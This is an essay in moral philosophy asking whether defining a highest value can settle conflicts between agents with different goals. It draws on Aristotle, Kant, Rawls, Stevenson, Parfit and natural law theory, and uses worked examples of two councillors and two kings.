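# Can a highest value be defined so that it settles conflicts between agents with different goals?

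## What an ultimate value is and what it would take to settle a conflict

An ultimate value is something a person seeks for its own sake and values above everything else. Philosophers also call it a final or terminal value, or the highest good. The Latin name, *summum bonum*, goes back to Cicero, who compared the philosophical schools of his day by what each considered the highest good. The Epicureans thought it was pleasure. Thomas Aquinas later identified it with God, and the utilitarians with the happiness of everyone.

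Many people have hoped to use an ultimate value to settle conflicts. Two parties who disagree about a tax or a treaty but agree on the highest good can ask which course serves it better, even if they agree on nothing else. Aristotle, Mill and Rawls each put something at the top of an ethical system, and German law puts human dignity there. However, an American ethics commission once reached agreement without sharing a first principle. Whether defining the highest value can settle a conflict depends on what the conflict is about and what counts as settling it.

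### Final values and the values below them

An agent is anyone who has goals and acts on them, such as a person, a firm or a government. Agents want most things for the sake of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this with the question of why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that helping satisfies their needs, which is good because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking why, eventually we can only answer that something is just good. That thing has final value, while something that is good because of what it leads to has instrumental value.

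Instrumental value depends on beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, imagines someone who wants to give his sister penicillin because he wants her to survive pneumonia. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, and his final aim would be exactly what it was before. (Many writers say "intrinsic" where this example calls for "final". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, argue that a thing can have value for its own sake because of its relations to other things, so "final" is the safer word.)

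A value hierarchy is an arrangement of values in which some stand above others, and "above" can mean three different things.

The lower value may be a means to the higher. *The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) gives the example of Alexander the Great, who in this account often ate and drank to be fit for battle and prayed to win the gods' favour for his conquests. A means is valuable only for what it helps achieve, so Alexander would have lost nothing by giving up the prayers if he had found a shorter route to conquest without them.

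The lower value may instead be part of the higher. Health is part of well-being, for example, so a healthy person already has some well-being. People can't drop a part as they would a means, because that would leave less of the whole. The philosopher Ruth Chang's covering values, the more inclusive values people use to compare two conflicting ones, have lower values as parts in this way.

A lower value may also give way to a higher one. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher, seems at one point to have held that any amount of virtue is better than any amount of pleasure. Pleasure would then be good in its own right, rather than as a means to virtue or a part of it, but virtue would take precedence whenever the two conflicted. Philosophers call this kind of strict ranking lexical priority, and Rawls gives it to liberty.

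What it takes to settle a conflict depends on which of these a speaker has in mind. People who disagree about means need facts, while those who disagree about parts need to know what mixture makes the best whole, which is much harder to work out. Where one value gives way to another, people need to know only which option does better on the higher value, but if the options tie on that, they are back to arguing about the lower one.

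### One value at the top, or several

Value monists hold that there is only one ultimate value, while value pluralists hold that there are several, none of which reduces to the others or to some further "supervalue" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Value Pluralism*, 2006). Almost everyone accepts that many different things are good at the level of ordinary choice. The dispute is about whether these goods all reduce to one ultimate value.

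Monism appeals to anyone who wants to resolve conflicts because it offers a common standard for comparing options. In *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, Blum (2023) explains that monists hope to settle every choice by calculating how much of the one value each option yields and choosing the option that yields the most. Without a common standard, monists argue, choosing between two values would be like asking whether apples are better than oranges. Monists don't have to make this calculation for every decision. People can live by secondary principles such as "do not lie" and turn to the ultimate value when those principles conflict, which is how Mill used general happiness.

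Pluralists reply that comparing amounts of a single value leaves something out. In Blum's example, a mayor rightly decides to build a highway through a forest to relieve traffic, but regrets the loss of the forest. Her regret seems reasonable, and it would be hard to explain if she had only chosen more of something over less of the same thing.

Even if monism is true, that alone does not settle conflicts, because two monists can disagree about what the one value is. One might name pleasure and the other the satisfaction of preferences. They can also agree on a word but little else. "Well-being", for example, may be shorthand for a group of values that includes pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. A theory that makes well-being the highest value may then be, in the phrase of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "only nominally monist".

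### Two councillors and one budget

Ana and Ben sit on a town council and have one budget to spend. They can build an irrigation system, build a clinic, or split the money and build a smaller version of each. The figures show how well each option serves what each councillor cares about.

| Option | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | 10 | 0 |
| Clinic | 0 | 10 |
| Split budget | 6 | 6 |

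Both of them sincerely say they want what is best for the town. The weakest rule they could draw from this is not to choose an option when another would suit them both better. That rule doesn't eliminate any of the three options, because switching from one to another always leaves one of the two agents worse off.

To get any further, the councillors have to say what "best" means, and different answers produce different winners. If a point is worth the same whoever receives it and "best" means the highest total, the split wins with 12, against 10 each for irrigation and the clinic. If Ana's points count double, perhaps because most of the town farms, irrigation wins with 20, against 18 for the split and 10 for the clinic. If "best" means "saves the most lives", the points don't measure it, and the councillors need to find out about droughts and infections. Both councillors could agree to the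 phrase so easily because all of these are reasonable readings of it.

Critics of the court of appeal argue more generally that a shared top value rarely constrains disagreement below it. A value gets wide agreement by being general, and the more general it is, the fewer options it excludes. If someone makes it specific enough to determine the split, Ana can fairly ask why she should accept that version.

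The objection is a good one, but it's easy to overstate, because "best for the town" does exclude some proposals. Ben couldn't defend spending the budget on a villa for himself as best for the town, and if the council takes the phrase seriously, many such proposals will never be made. The council therefore hears the hard cases, in which each side can honestly describe its option as the best for the town.

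### Where conflicts come from

The figures show that Ana and Ben want different things from the budget. They don't show why, and there are at least four possibilities.

They may hold different beliefs about means. Both want to prevent as many deaths as possible, but Ana expects drought to kill more people and Ben expects disease to. Yudkowsky describes opponents on gun control who both want less crime but disagree about whether a ban would reduce it. Evidence settles this kind of conflict. A definition helps only by fixing which evidence is relevant, for instance whether the councillors should count deaths or lost years of life.

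They may weigh shared aims differently. Both care about harvests and health, but Ana cares relatively more about harvests. A definition can address this conflict by specifying the weights. If "best for the town" means half harvests and half health, on some agreed measure of each, anyone who accepts the definition can work out an answer, but they may not both accept it.

Ana and Ben may have different final aims. Perhaps Ana wants to preserve the farming way of life for its own sake and Ben is indifferent to it. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson called this disagreement in attitude, rather than disagreement in belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes one of his examples, in which a mother doesn't want her son John to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway. There is no fact left for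 them to discover, and a definition of "a good life for John" would only show where they disagree.

Differences of this kind may well be common among ultimate values. Rigoli compares Alexander with Socrates, who lived for philosophical discussion, and Anthony of Egypt, who withdrew to the desert to be closer to God. He proposes that people adopt whichever ultimate value they expect to secure basic rewards such as food, protection and esteem, and then pursue it as an end in itself, even when something else would bring more of those rewards. The model is theoretical, and he illustrates it with made-up probabilities for Alexander, so it proves little by itself. But if it is roughly right, people with the same basic needs and different experiences will end up with different ultimate values.

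Finally, the councillors may have agent-relative aims, whose descriptions refer to the agent who holds them. Suppose that each councillor's real goal is "that I become mayor". The words are identical, but Ana's goal is that Ana become mayor and Ben's is that Ben does. An agent-neutral aim, such as "that the town have clean water", describes the same state of affairs whoever holds it. Defining "mayor" more carefully won't resolve the conflict between Ana and Ben, because only one of them can get the job.

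Real conflicts usually mix these sources. Stevenson's example is a wage dispute in which the union and the company disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and about whether wages should go up. Better information might bring the two sides closer, or it might leave them as far apart as before.

### What a definition changes

Suppose the council clerk writes into the minutes that "best for the town" shall mean "having the highest total". This is a stipulative definition. It sets how people will use a phrase, without making any claim about how they used it before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of "raimex", a word invented to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are then certain to be rational, but this teaches us nothing about the world.

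In the same way, it is now certain that the split budget is best for the town. But the clerk has defined a phrase without changing anyone's aims. Ana can agree that the split budget is best for the town in the clerk's sense and still want irrigation, because what is best in that sense isn't what she cares about most.

Other kinds of definition are harder to reject. A descriptive definition aims to match existing usage, so a poor fit counts against it. An explicative definition respects the central uses of a term and stipulates the rest. Philosophers who define the highest good usually mean to do something like this. If the clerk could show Ana that she had meant the highest total all along, voting for irrigation would go against her own commitment. But the pressure on her would come from that commitment, which the definition would only have revealed.

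A definition can move people directly in one way. Stevenson observed that attitudes "are altered not only by judgments but by definitions". The encyclopedia article *Stevenson, Charles L. (1908–1979)* gives the example of people in retreat who declare that true courage is knowing when to run. They keep the praise that goes with the word and change what it applies to. Ben might try the same thing with "true prosperity is health", and it might work, but Ana can reply with her own definition. In Leslie Allan's summary of Stevenson's view, persuasive definitions are attempts to prove the speaker's convictions true by definition. Ana and Ben would still have their original disagreement, but they would be arguing about how to define a word.

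### Four tests

Settling a conflict takes more than ending it. Ana could end this one with a bribe. For an ultimate value to settle it, four things have to hold:

1. The ultimate value is the same aim for every agent who holds it.
2. It gives a verdict on the dispute.
3. It gives the same verdict whoever applies it.
4. It gives the losing agent a reason to accept that verdict.

Agents can appeal to a shared value only if they have the same aim, and describing their aims in the same words is not enough. If two councillors both live by "my own career comes first", each is trying to advance a different career, so the principle can't settle a conflict between them.

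The "best for the town" example shows why a value must give a verdict to settle a conflict. That aim may be fully shared and agent-neutral, but it doesn't rule out any of the three options.

A value can also give different people different verdicts. Some pluralists believe that a person with practical wisdom can see which of two conflicting values matters more, but can't justify the choice any further. Suppose that is true, and that Ana sees irrigation as more important while Ben sees the clinic as more important. One of them may be wrong, but neither can justify their choice to the other, and a third councillor who judges for herself only adds another opinion.

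The hardest requirement is to give the losing agent a reason to accept the outcome, and a theory can meet the other three without meeting this one. Blum considers a choice between giving eight units of pleasure to one person and ten to another. A hedonist who cares only about quantity chooses the ten, and anyone can check that this kind of hedonism requires it. On the strict version of the theory, the choice involves no loss to regret, because pleasure matters regardless of whose it is. But the first person gets nothing, and may reasonably wonder why the total should matter to them.

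Such a person might accept the decision because they hold the ultimate value themselves and care about it more than about their own share, because they expect to come out ahead over many such decisions, or because they agreed beforehand to abide by the result. Being told "that is what the word means" would not satisfy them. If Ben has no better reason than that, he will go along with irrigation only while Ana has more power than he does, and will reopen the question as soon as she loses it.

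## Aristotle's happiness: agreement on the name of the highest good

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC, that nearly everyone calls the highest good happiness but people disagree about what happiness is. His word was *eudaimonia*, which means a life that goes well as a whole rather than a cheerful mood, and many translators now prefer "flourishing". In the first book he tries to move from the shared word to a definition that would help people decide how to live. If he succeeded, people who disagree about how to live could appeal to that definition.

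### The chain of ends

Aristotle begins by observing that every activity aims at some good, and that some of these aims serve others. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding serves military strategy, which aims at victory. The higher end is always worth more than the lower one, because people pursue the lower for its sake. He thinks this chain can't go on for ever. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, our desire would be "empty and vain", in W. D. Ross's 1908 translation. So if there is an end that we want for its own sake, and for which we want everything else, it must be the chief good. Knowing what it is would help us as a target helps an archer.

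Aristotle assigns the study of the highest good to politics, because politics determines which skills a city needs and who should learn them. Even strategy, economics and rhetoric come under it. A general and a treasurer who both want the same money can therefore refer their dispute to politics, since its end includes both of theirs.

Most people identify happiness with something obvious such as pleasure, wealth or honour, and the same man may name health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. Aristotle rejects these candidates. Wealth is only useful for getting other things, and a life of pleasure, he says, suits cattle. Honour depends on the people who give it, while the highest good should be hard to take away. Even virtue alone is not enough, since a virtuous person could sleep through life or suffer terrible misfortunes. Aristotle also rejects Plato's proposal that all good things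 share a single Form of goodness. He argues that honour, wisdom and pleasure are good in different ways, and that a carpenter would not build better for having seen the Form.

Aristotle says the highest good must meet two conditions. It must be final, meaning that we always choose it for itself and never for anything else. Happiness meets this condition better than honour, pleasure or virtue, which we choose partly for themselves and partly because we think they will make us happy. It must also be self-sufficient, meaning that on its own it makes life desirable and lacking in nothing. He has in mind a life among family, friends and fellow citizens rather than a solitary one. But he admits that to call happiness the chief good "seems a platitude", and nobody has yet learned from it what to do.

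### The function argument

To define happiness, Aristotle asks what human beings are for. A flute-player's good lies in playing the flute, and a sculptor's in sculpting. Carpenters and tanners have functions, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so presumably a human being has one too. That function must be distinctively human. We share nutrition and growth with plants, and perception with other animals, so the active use of reason remains. A good lyre-player plays the lyre well, and likewise a good human being uses reason well, which means with virtue. The human good is therefore activity of the soul in accordance with virtue or, if there are several virtues, with "the best and most complete" of them. This activity must last for a complete life, because a short time is not enough to make someone happy.

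This would be a much better way to settle a dispute than having the council clerk write a definition into the minutes. If the argument works, a man who spends his life getting rich has made a mistake about his own good, and finding this out would give him a reason to change. The losing side would have the kind of reason that the fourth test requires, at least where the dispute is about how to live. (Each person may still put his own happiness before everyone else's, which is a separate source of conflict.)

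There are well-known doubts about whether Aristotle's function argument works. Hands and feet can have functions without the whole person having one. Being good at an activity is also different from having a good life, since a soldier may die because he does exactly what a good soldier does. Aristotle needs excellent human activity to be good *for* the person who engages in it, and the example of the lyre-player doesn't show this.

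Even someone who accepts the definition may not get much help from it. Ana and Ben could both agree that the town's residents should live actively and virtuously and still disagree about whether to build an irrigation system or a clinic. Aristotle describes his account as an outline for others to fill in, and warns against expecting more precision than the subject allows. He also says that lectures on politics won't help young people, because they lack experience and follow their passions, and that a student must already have "been brought up in good habits". If so, much of the agreement among his students would come from their upbringing, and he has little to offer an opponent who grew up with different habits.

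### Do all the chains stop in the same place?

The argument for a single highest end may also contain an elementary mistake. Peter Geach, in an essay on the history of the fallacy, and Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), both accused Aristotle of it. Every chain of "for the sake of" may stop at something we want for itself without all the chains stopping at the same thing, just as every road ends somewhere but not all roads need end in the same place. A woman might work to earn money to look after her children, and also practise scales to play the piano, which she just enjoys. These chains have different ends, and if she has to choose between an evening with the children and an evening at the piano, there may be no higher end by which to decide.

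Anscombe accepted only a weaker claim, that some chains of reasons must exist if people act intentionally at all. This is compatible with many chains that stop in many places.

Whether Aristotle made the mistake depends on how we read one difficult sentence about empty desire. *Aristotle on the Best Good* (Vranas, 2005) sets out the competing readings. J. L. Ackrill thought the only natural reading was that Aristotle was trying to prove that there is one end for everything, with the remark about endless chains as the proof. Other scholars, including W. F. R. Hardie, Bernard Williams and Richard Kraut, reply that Aristotle may only be saying what would follow *if* there were such an end. A few pages later he allows that there may be more than one. Ackrill answers that, on that reading, the remark about endless chains would serve no purpose in the sentence.

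Vranas, following a neglected paper by Michael Wedin, finds a use for the remark about endless chains. An end is universal if people pursue every end for its sake, and non-instrumental if they don't pursue it for the sake of any *other* end. The two assumptions are that there is a universal end, H, and that there is at least one non-instrumental end. People pursue every other end for the sake of H, so only H can be non-instrumental. There can't be a second universal end, because people would then pursue H for its sake and H would be instrumental. Together, the assumptions guarantee that there is exactly one highest end, though neither does so alone. On this reading, the remark supports the second assumption, and the main inference is valid.

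Vranas admits that, on this reading, a chain of ends could still go round in a circle, neither stopping at a final end nor going on through infinitely many. Someone might exercise to sleep well, sleep well to work well, and work to pay for the gym. He concludes that Aristotle did commit a fallacy, but a subtler one than he is usually accused of.

*The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2*, a 2020 conference paper, offers another defence. It treats human pursuits as branching trees, each with one highest end, though there may be several trees. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, reads the claim about empty desire as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology, which is more plausible than reading it as a general law.

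These defences protect Aristotle mostly by reading him as claiming less. On most of them, he has not proved in that sentence that a single highest end exists. If there are several separate hierarchies of ends, two people whose highest ends differ have no higher end to appeal to. Aristotle's case for a single hierarchy then rests on his claim that politics governs every other pursuit. That claim may describe how a city allocates money and training, but the woman at the piano could reasonably deny that she plays for the sake of the city.

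### One end that governs, or one that includes

In 1965, Hardie distinguished two ways a single highest end could relate to other goods. A dominant end is one good that takes precedence over all the others. An inclusive end consists of many goods, suitably arranged.

Hardie thought that Aristotle mostly had a dominant end in mind, namely philosophical contemplation, which he praises in the tenth and last book as the best activity. Ackrill argued in 1974 that happiness in the first book is inclusive, meaning that it is made up of other goods. Putting is for the sake of playing golf because it is part of playing, whereas buying clubs is only preparation. Pleasure and virtue could be "for the sake of" happiness in the same way that putting is for the sake of golf. This fits the passage on self-sufficiency, where Aristotle says that happiness is not one good among others, since adding even the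 smallest good would then improve it. But the phrase "the best and most complete" virtue counts against Ackrill, because it seems to pick out one virtue, and an inclusive reading of the first book is hard to reconcile with the tenth. *Aristotle's Criteria for Happiness* (2013) notes that John Cooper, another leading scholar, no longer regards the inclusive reading as established.

If contemplation is the dominant end, a city can rank its projects by how much contemplation they make possible, but few citizens would agree to the ranking. It's much easier to agree that a good life includes health, friendship and knowledge, but this doesn't settle which to give up when they conflict.

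Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, explains why philosophers have found dominant ends so attractive. A person has many aims and often no standard for choosing between them. If all of them served one end, every hard choice would become a question about means, and only missing information or difficult calculations could keep her from answering it. The theorist wants a method that a person can follow for herself, that works for any choice, and that is sure to find the best option under favourable conditions. Happiness can't serve as such an end in Rawls's theory, because he thinks a person is happy when she is successfully carrying out a rational plan for her life. Reidy (2014), in *Dominant end theories*, explains that this plan comes from her various ends. She would therefore need to arrange those ends before she could know what would make her happy.

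The dominant end therefore has to be something else, and Rawls thinks every candidate is either too vague or fanatical. Power and wealth are definite enough to guide choices, but someone who never moderated the pursuit of wealth for the sake of anything else would seem inhuman. His main religious example is Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, for whom the dominant end is to serve God and so save one's soul. Ignatius holds that we should prefer health to sickness, or a long life to a short one, only as far as this serves God, and otherwise be as indifferent as a balanced pair of scales. Rawls thinks the vagueness of this end hides how extreme the view is. When neither revelation nor reason makes God's intentions clear, as is usually the case with disputed questions, the believer has to balance competing principles like everyone else.

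Rawls argues that hedonism, which makes pleasure the only ultimate value, doesn't solve the problem. Hedonists don't have to become obsessed with any one activity, because people find pleasure in many. But if pleasure is a feeling definite enough to measure, caring about it above all else is as unbalanced as caring only about money. Pleasures also differ in kind, intensity and length, so someone who has to choose between a short, intense pleasure and a long, mild one faces the original problem again. Rawls concludes that no single aim can guide all our choices, and that we should agree on principles of justice first and form our aims within them.

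Ignatius has had defenders. Dombrowski (2011), in *Inclusive Ends, Dominant Ends, and Politics*, asked whether the saint was irrational, and Weithman (2011), in *Dominant Ends, Fanaticism, and Public Reasoning*, responded in the same issue of the journal. Rawls concedes that a life devoted to God has room for play and amusement because they rest the mind. A believer could go further and argue that if God wants people to love their friends for their own sake, then serving God requires the attachments that Rawls expects it to crowd out. This reply makes Ignatius much less of a fanatic, but it also brings his dominant end close to an inclusive one, so he again needs some way to decide between a friend and a sick parent.

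A believer might also reject an earlier step in the argument. Rawls grants that subordinating everything to one end breaks no principle of rational choice, but he says it strikes us as irrational, "or more likely as mad". It may not strike a devout Jesuit that way. The charge of vagueness is harder to avoid, because it doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is mad.

### Winning the argument about the word

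G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains the best-known argument against trying to identify the highest good by definition. If someone defines "good" as "pleasant", we can still ask whether a pleasant thing is good, and the question seems to be a real one. By contrast, nobody who knows English would seriously ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore inferred that "good" does not mean "pleasant", and he thought the same test would rule out any other definition of the word.

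The argument proves less than Moore hoped. People once wondered whether water was H₂O, and it was, even though "water" and "H₂O" have different meanings. Goodness might similarly turn out to be pleasure or excellent activity, but someone would have to discover this, as Aristotle tried to do with the function argument. Moore's test is still a fair objection to anyone who tries to win a dispute by defining a word. If Ben defines happiness as freedom from pain and worry, Ana can grant that a life is free of pain and worry and still ask whether it is the best one to aim at.

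People still offer such definitions because, as Stevenson saw, a persuasive definition can transfer a word's praise to something new. In another of his examples, people use "cultured" to praise those who are widely read and know the arts, and then someone who cares more about imagination says that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. "Happiness" is well suited to this treatment because almost everyone approves of it but people disagree widely about what it covers.

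Suppose Ana tells the council that true happiness is working one's own land, and Ben says it is good health. The clerk rules for Ben. Ana still wants irrigation, as she did after the clerk's first definition, and she can make the same case using the word "flourishing" instead. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested testing disputes like this by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement is left. If "happiness" were banned, Ana and Ben would still want different things from the budget.

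They had reason to argue about the word. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that people who use a word in different senses can still have a real disagreement about how to use it, which they call metalinguistic negotiation. One of their examples, taken from Peter Ludlow, is an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both speakers may know everything about the horse's races and still disagree about whether "athlete" should cover horses. This matters if they are deciding whom to honour in a list of great athletes.

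The definition of a word matters more when laws or government rules depend on it. If the town's charter requires the council to spend its money on the happiness of residents, whoever controls the meaning of "happiness" controls the budget. Ana and Ben then have good reason to argue over the meaning. But they would be arguing about which definition the council should adopt, and neither can settle that by citing a definition. A ruling on the meaning would decide how the council spends the money only because the charter has authority over the council.

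### A shared idea of flourishing

Perhaps Ana and Ben have too little in common to be a fair test. Natural law theorists share far more. They follow Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas in basing morality on human nature and human flourishing, and they largely agree on what flourishing includes. Shea (2022), in *Value Comparability in Natural Law Ethics*, gives a representative list of basic goods:

- life and health
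- knowledge
- work and play
- the appreciation of beauty
- friendship
- religion

Natural law theorists agree that each basic good is good in itself, that none reduces to another, and that no common unit measures them all. But they disagree about whether the goods can be ranked. Classical natural law theorists usually rank them, and the mainstream view among them puts knowledge and the other goods of reason at the top. The "new" natural law theorists, led by Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle, deny that any basic good is better than, worse than or equal to another. On their view, we can't even say whether the play in a particular board game is worth more than the health in a particular workout.

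Shea defends ranking goods by appealing to ordinary judgments. Someone with a life-threatening illness should go to hospital rather than out to dinner with a friend, which suggests that health matters more than friendship in that case. Shea also expects that most people forced to choose between a severe brain injury and losing the ability to walk or see would keep their minds, because they think mental flourishing matters more. He also argues that we need such comparisons to resolve some conflicts between duties, as when a man breaks a promise to help a friend move because his son has been badly hurt.

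The hospital example is weaker than it looks. Shea himself points out that staying alive is a condition for having any other good, and that a friendship can survive a missed dinner. A new natural law theorist could say that going to hospital also protects the friendship, so the patient doesn't have to rank one good above the other. The villain's choice is harder to explain this way, although a brain injury would also damage several goods at once.

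Finnis replies more generally that each basic good can reasonably seem the most important when we focus on it, and that a person's ranking comes from the life he has chosen. So a scholar can put knowledge first and a monk religion, without either being wrong. Shea accepts this only for some cases. Infants have no life plan, yet parents can tell that an infant needs health more than art. We also criticise life plans that get the order wrong, such as that of a workaholic who hardly sees his children.

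Grisez, Boyle and Finnis allow some priorities too, but they base them on morality rather than on the worth of the goods. For instance, they say children should normally put obedience to their parents first, because family solidarity is necessary for survival. Shea answers that this changes the subject, since his examples are about what makes a life go better. He also thinks it gets natural law backwards, because if morality rests on what is good for people, a moral priority should rest on some greater good.

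If Finnis is right, two people can accept the same list of goods, reason well, and reach opposite rankings, so the shared ultimate value fails the third test even among its most committed supporters. If Shea is right, it does better, but not well enough to settle hard cases. Flourishing is then the covering value for comparing health with worship, but people still have to make the comparison. Shea claims only that some goods outrank others in some cases, other things being equal. He describes as agonising the decisions people faced in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had to weigh the risk of infection against work, school, friendship and religious services. Two natural law theorists who agreed that health and worship can be compared could still have disagreed about whether to close the churches.

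## Two kings who both want Milan: the same aim in words, different aims in fact

People who agree completely about what happiness is can still conflict if each of them cares most about his own. Their agreement may even make things worse, because they will then want the same things. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant was surprised that intelligent men had proposed the desire for happiness as a moral law on the ground that everyone has it. He argued that if everyone lived by that law, the result would be the opposite of harmony.

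Kant's example is a pledge by Francis I of France to the Emperor Charles V: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also." Both wanted Milan. Kant compares them to a married couple in a satirical poem who are bent on ruin and live in marvelous harmony, because each wishes what the other does.

### One sentence, two aims

Each king could write his aim as "I hold Milan". The words would be the same, but "I" refers to Francis when Francis writes it and to Charles when Charles does. Francis wants Francis to hold the city and Charles wants Charles to hold it, so at most one of them can get what he wants.

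The kings' aim is agent-relative, like the two councillors' wish to become mayor, whereas "that Milan be at peace" is agent-neutral. One test is to replace every "I" and "my" in an aim with the name of the person who has it. "I hold Milan" then becomes a different aim for each king, while "Milan is at peace" stays the same.

Removing the "I" from an aim doesn't guarantee agreement. Francis might want a French king to hold Milan, whether or not he is that king, while Charles wants a Habsburg to hold it. A French courtier could share Francis's aim exactly, and the war would still go on. To settle the conflict, the two kings would need to share an agent-neutral aim.

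Agent-relative aims don't have to be selfish. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, combines the distinction with another one, between aims about what happens and aims about what people do, and gives an example of each combination:

| | About what happens | About what people do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-neutral | that no child goes hungry | that parents look after their own children |
| Agent-relative | that my own children don't go hungry | that I look after my own children |

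A mother who goes without dinner so that her children can eat is hardly selfish, but her aim is still different from her neighbour's.

Much of ordinary morality is agent-relative too. Suppose a woman could prevent several acts of coercion by coercing one person. She should do it if her aim is that there be less coercion, but not if her aim is that she herself not coerce anyone. Parfit thinks most of us hold moral beliefs of the second kind. Anyone who insists on an agent-neutral highest value therefore has to give up some common moral beliefs, or at least restate them in an unfamiliar form.

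### Two parents who both do their best

The kings' aims clash because only one of them can have Milan. Parfit shows that agent-relative aims can also lead to bad outcomes when everyone could have done well.

Suppose that Ana and Ben each have a child, and that each wants above all that his or her own child do well. They can't communicate. Each can either give 1 unit of some benefit to their own child or give 2 units to the other's. (Parfit only ranks the outcomes from best to worst, so the figures are just an illustration.)

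| | Ben helps his own child | Ben helps Ana's child |
|---|---|---|
| Ana helps her own child | Ana's child 1, Ben's child 1 | Ana's child 3, Ben's child 0 |
| Ana helps Ben's child | Ana's child 0, Ben's child 3 | Ana's child 2, Ben's child 2 |

If Ben helps his own child, Ana's child gets 1 with Ana's help and nothing without it. If Ben helps Ana's child, she gets 3 with Ana's help and 2 without it. Either way, Ana's child is better off by 1 if Ana helps her, and Ben can reason in the same way about his. So both parents help their own child and each child gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both parents had helped the other's child.

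Both parents did what would best achieve their own aims, without selfishness or error, and as a result both achieved less. Parfit calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" when it is certain that, if everyone follows it successfully, each person will achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. This can happen when people have different aims, each person's success depends partly on what the others do, and nobody's choice affects what the others choose. The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each shorten their own sentence by confessing, but both serve longer than if they had both kept quiet.

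Now suppose that Ana and Ben both want the two children together to get as much as possible. Each of them adds 2 to the total by helping the other's child and only 1 by helping their own, so they help each other's children and the total is 4 instead of 2. Parfit argues that no theory with common aims can be self-defeating in this way. If what people do together produces the best outcome, nobody could have improved on it by acting differently, so everyone was already following the theory.

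A common aim doesn't guarantee the best outcome, though. Two rescuers may both want to free a man from under a beam that neither could lift alone. Each digs with his hands because, while the other is digging, that is the most useful thing he can do. The man would be out sooner if they both lifted the beam. Parfit accepts that a common aim can fail to direct people to the best outcome in cases like this, but it never directs them away from that outcome.

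An egoist can reply to the case of the two parents that her theory is about what is rational for one person, not a rule for a group. Parfit accepts this defence of egoism but denies that it works for morality, which on most views is an answer to the question of how we should all act. The defence also doesn't work for a value that people propose to settle their conflicts, because they are proposing it as a standard for everyone involved.

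If Ana and Ben could talk, they might not need a common aim. Each could promise to help the other's child on condition that the other promises the same. Making that promise is the best thing Ana can do for her own child, so she can keep her agent-relative aim and still get the better outcome. Parfit extends the idea to larger groups. On an overfished lake, each poor fisherman feeds his children slightly better by catching more, whatever the others do, but if nobody holds back, all the children go hungry. Parfit suggests that each should hold back if he believes enough others will, where "enough" means that the children of those who hold back are better fed than if nobody had.

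The kings can't make a bargain like this over Milan alone, because they can't both have all of it. Charles might offer Francis money or another province, but if Francis accepts because he prefers the offer to Milan, then holding Milan was never his highest value.

### From one's own happiness to everyone's

One way to repair the kings' principle is to replace one's own happiness with everyone's. If Francis and Charles both put the general happiness first, they would share an aim, and they could ask under which ruler people would be happier. But Francis may see no reason to make this change. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that reason supported both pursuing one's own happiness and pursuing everyone's, and he found no way to decide between them.

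Kant thought that even this would not give them a law. People know what causes happiness only from experience, and each person judges it from his own changing point of view, so they can at most find rules that are right on average. Kant had already argued that "happiness" is "only a general name" for whatever a person's feelings of pleasure and pain lead him to want, and that even one person's wants change over time. Different judges will therefore arrive at different rules that share only "a common title". Francis might sincerely believe that people would be happiest under French government, and Charles that they would be happiest under his own.

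It is a bigger problem that judges may disagree than that some rules hold only on average. If a rule against lying is right in nearly every case, people can use it to settle nearly every case, provided they can recognise the exceptions. But if judges disagree, the kings are back to arguing over Milan. Kant exaggerates, though, when he claims that judgements must vary endlessly. Everyone knows that famine and plague make people miserable, and evidence can reduce disagreement about less obvious questions. Mill, who made the general happiness the highest standard in ethics, relied on this kind of accumulated experience.

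Kant also asks for more than is needed to settle a dispute. He says that even if all rational beings agreed about what gives them pleasure and how to get it, the pursuit of happiness couldn't be a law, because their agreement would be an accident and a law has to hold necessarily. This may be a good reason not to base morality on happiness. But if Francis and Charles happened to agree about what would make people happy, and both cared about that most, they could still settle the question of Milan.

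### A law about the form of a rule

Kant concludes that the moral law can't depend on wanting any particular thing, whether Milan or the happiness of mankind. He calls the thing wanted the "matter" of a rule. Without it, only the rule's form is left to judge, which means judging whether the rule could hold for everyone. His law is that people should act only on maxims (their own rules of action) that could also be laws for everyone.

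In Kant's example, a man has made it his maxim to increase his fortune by every safe means. He is holding a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it, so he could safely keep the money. He asks whether it could be a law that everyone may deny having received a deposit when nobody can prove it. Kant says such a law "would annihilate itself", because nobody would make deposits any more. The man must therefore give the money back, however much he wants it.

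Kant grants that every choice has an object and that a man may pursue his own happiness. But the man can make this pursuit a law for everyone only if he includes the happiness of others, so he has a duty to promote their happiness whether or not he feels sympathy for them.

The law also gives the right answer for the two parents. Parfit points out that Ana could not rationally will that all parents put their own children first, since her child would then get 1 instead of 2. He concludes that a Kantian morality can't be directly collectively self-defeating. If Ana and Ben followed the law, they would help each other's children, even though they can't communicate and each still cares most about their own child.

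### The charge that the law is empty

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel objected that Kant's test has no content of its own. He argued that a world without property involves no more contradiction than a world without some particular family, or without human beings at all. Theft contradicts something only if we have already assumed that property should exist. Kant has shown that there would be no deposits if everyone denied having received them, but an opponent of private wealth might welcome that.

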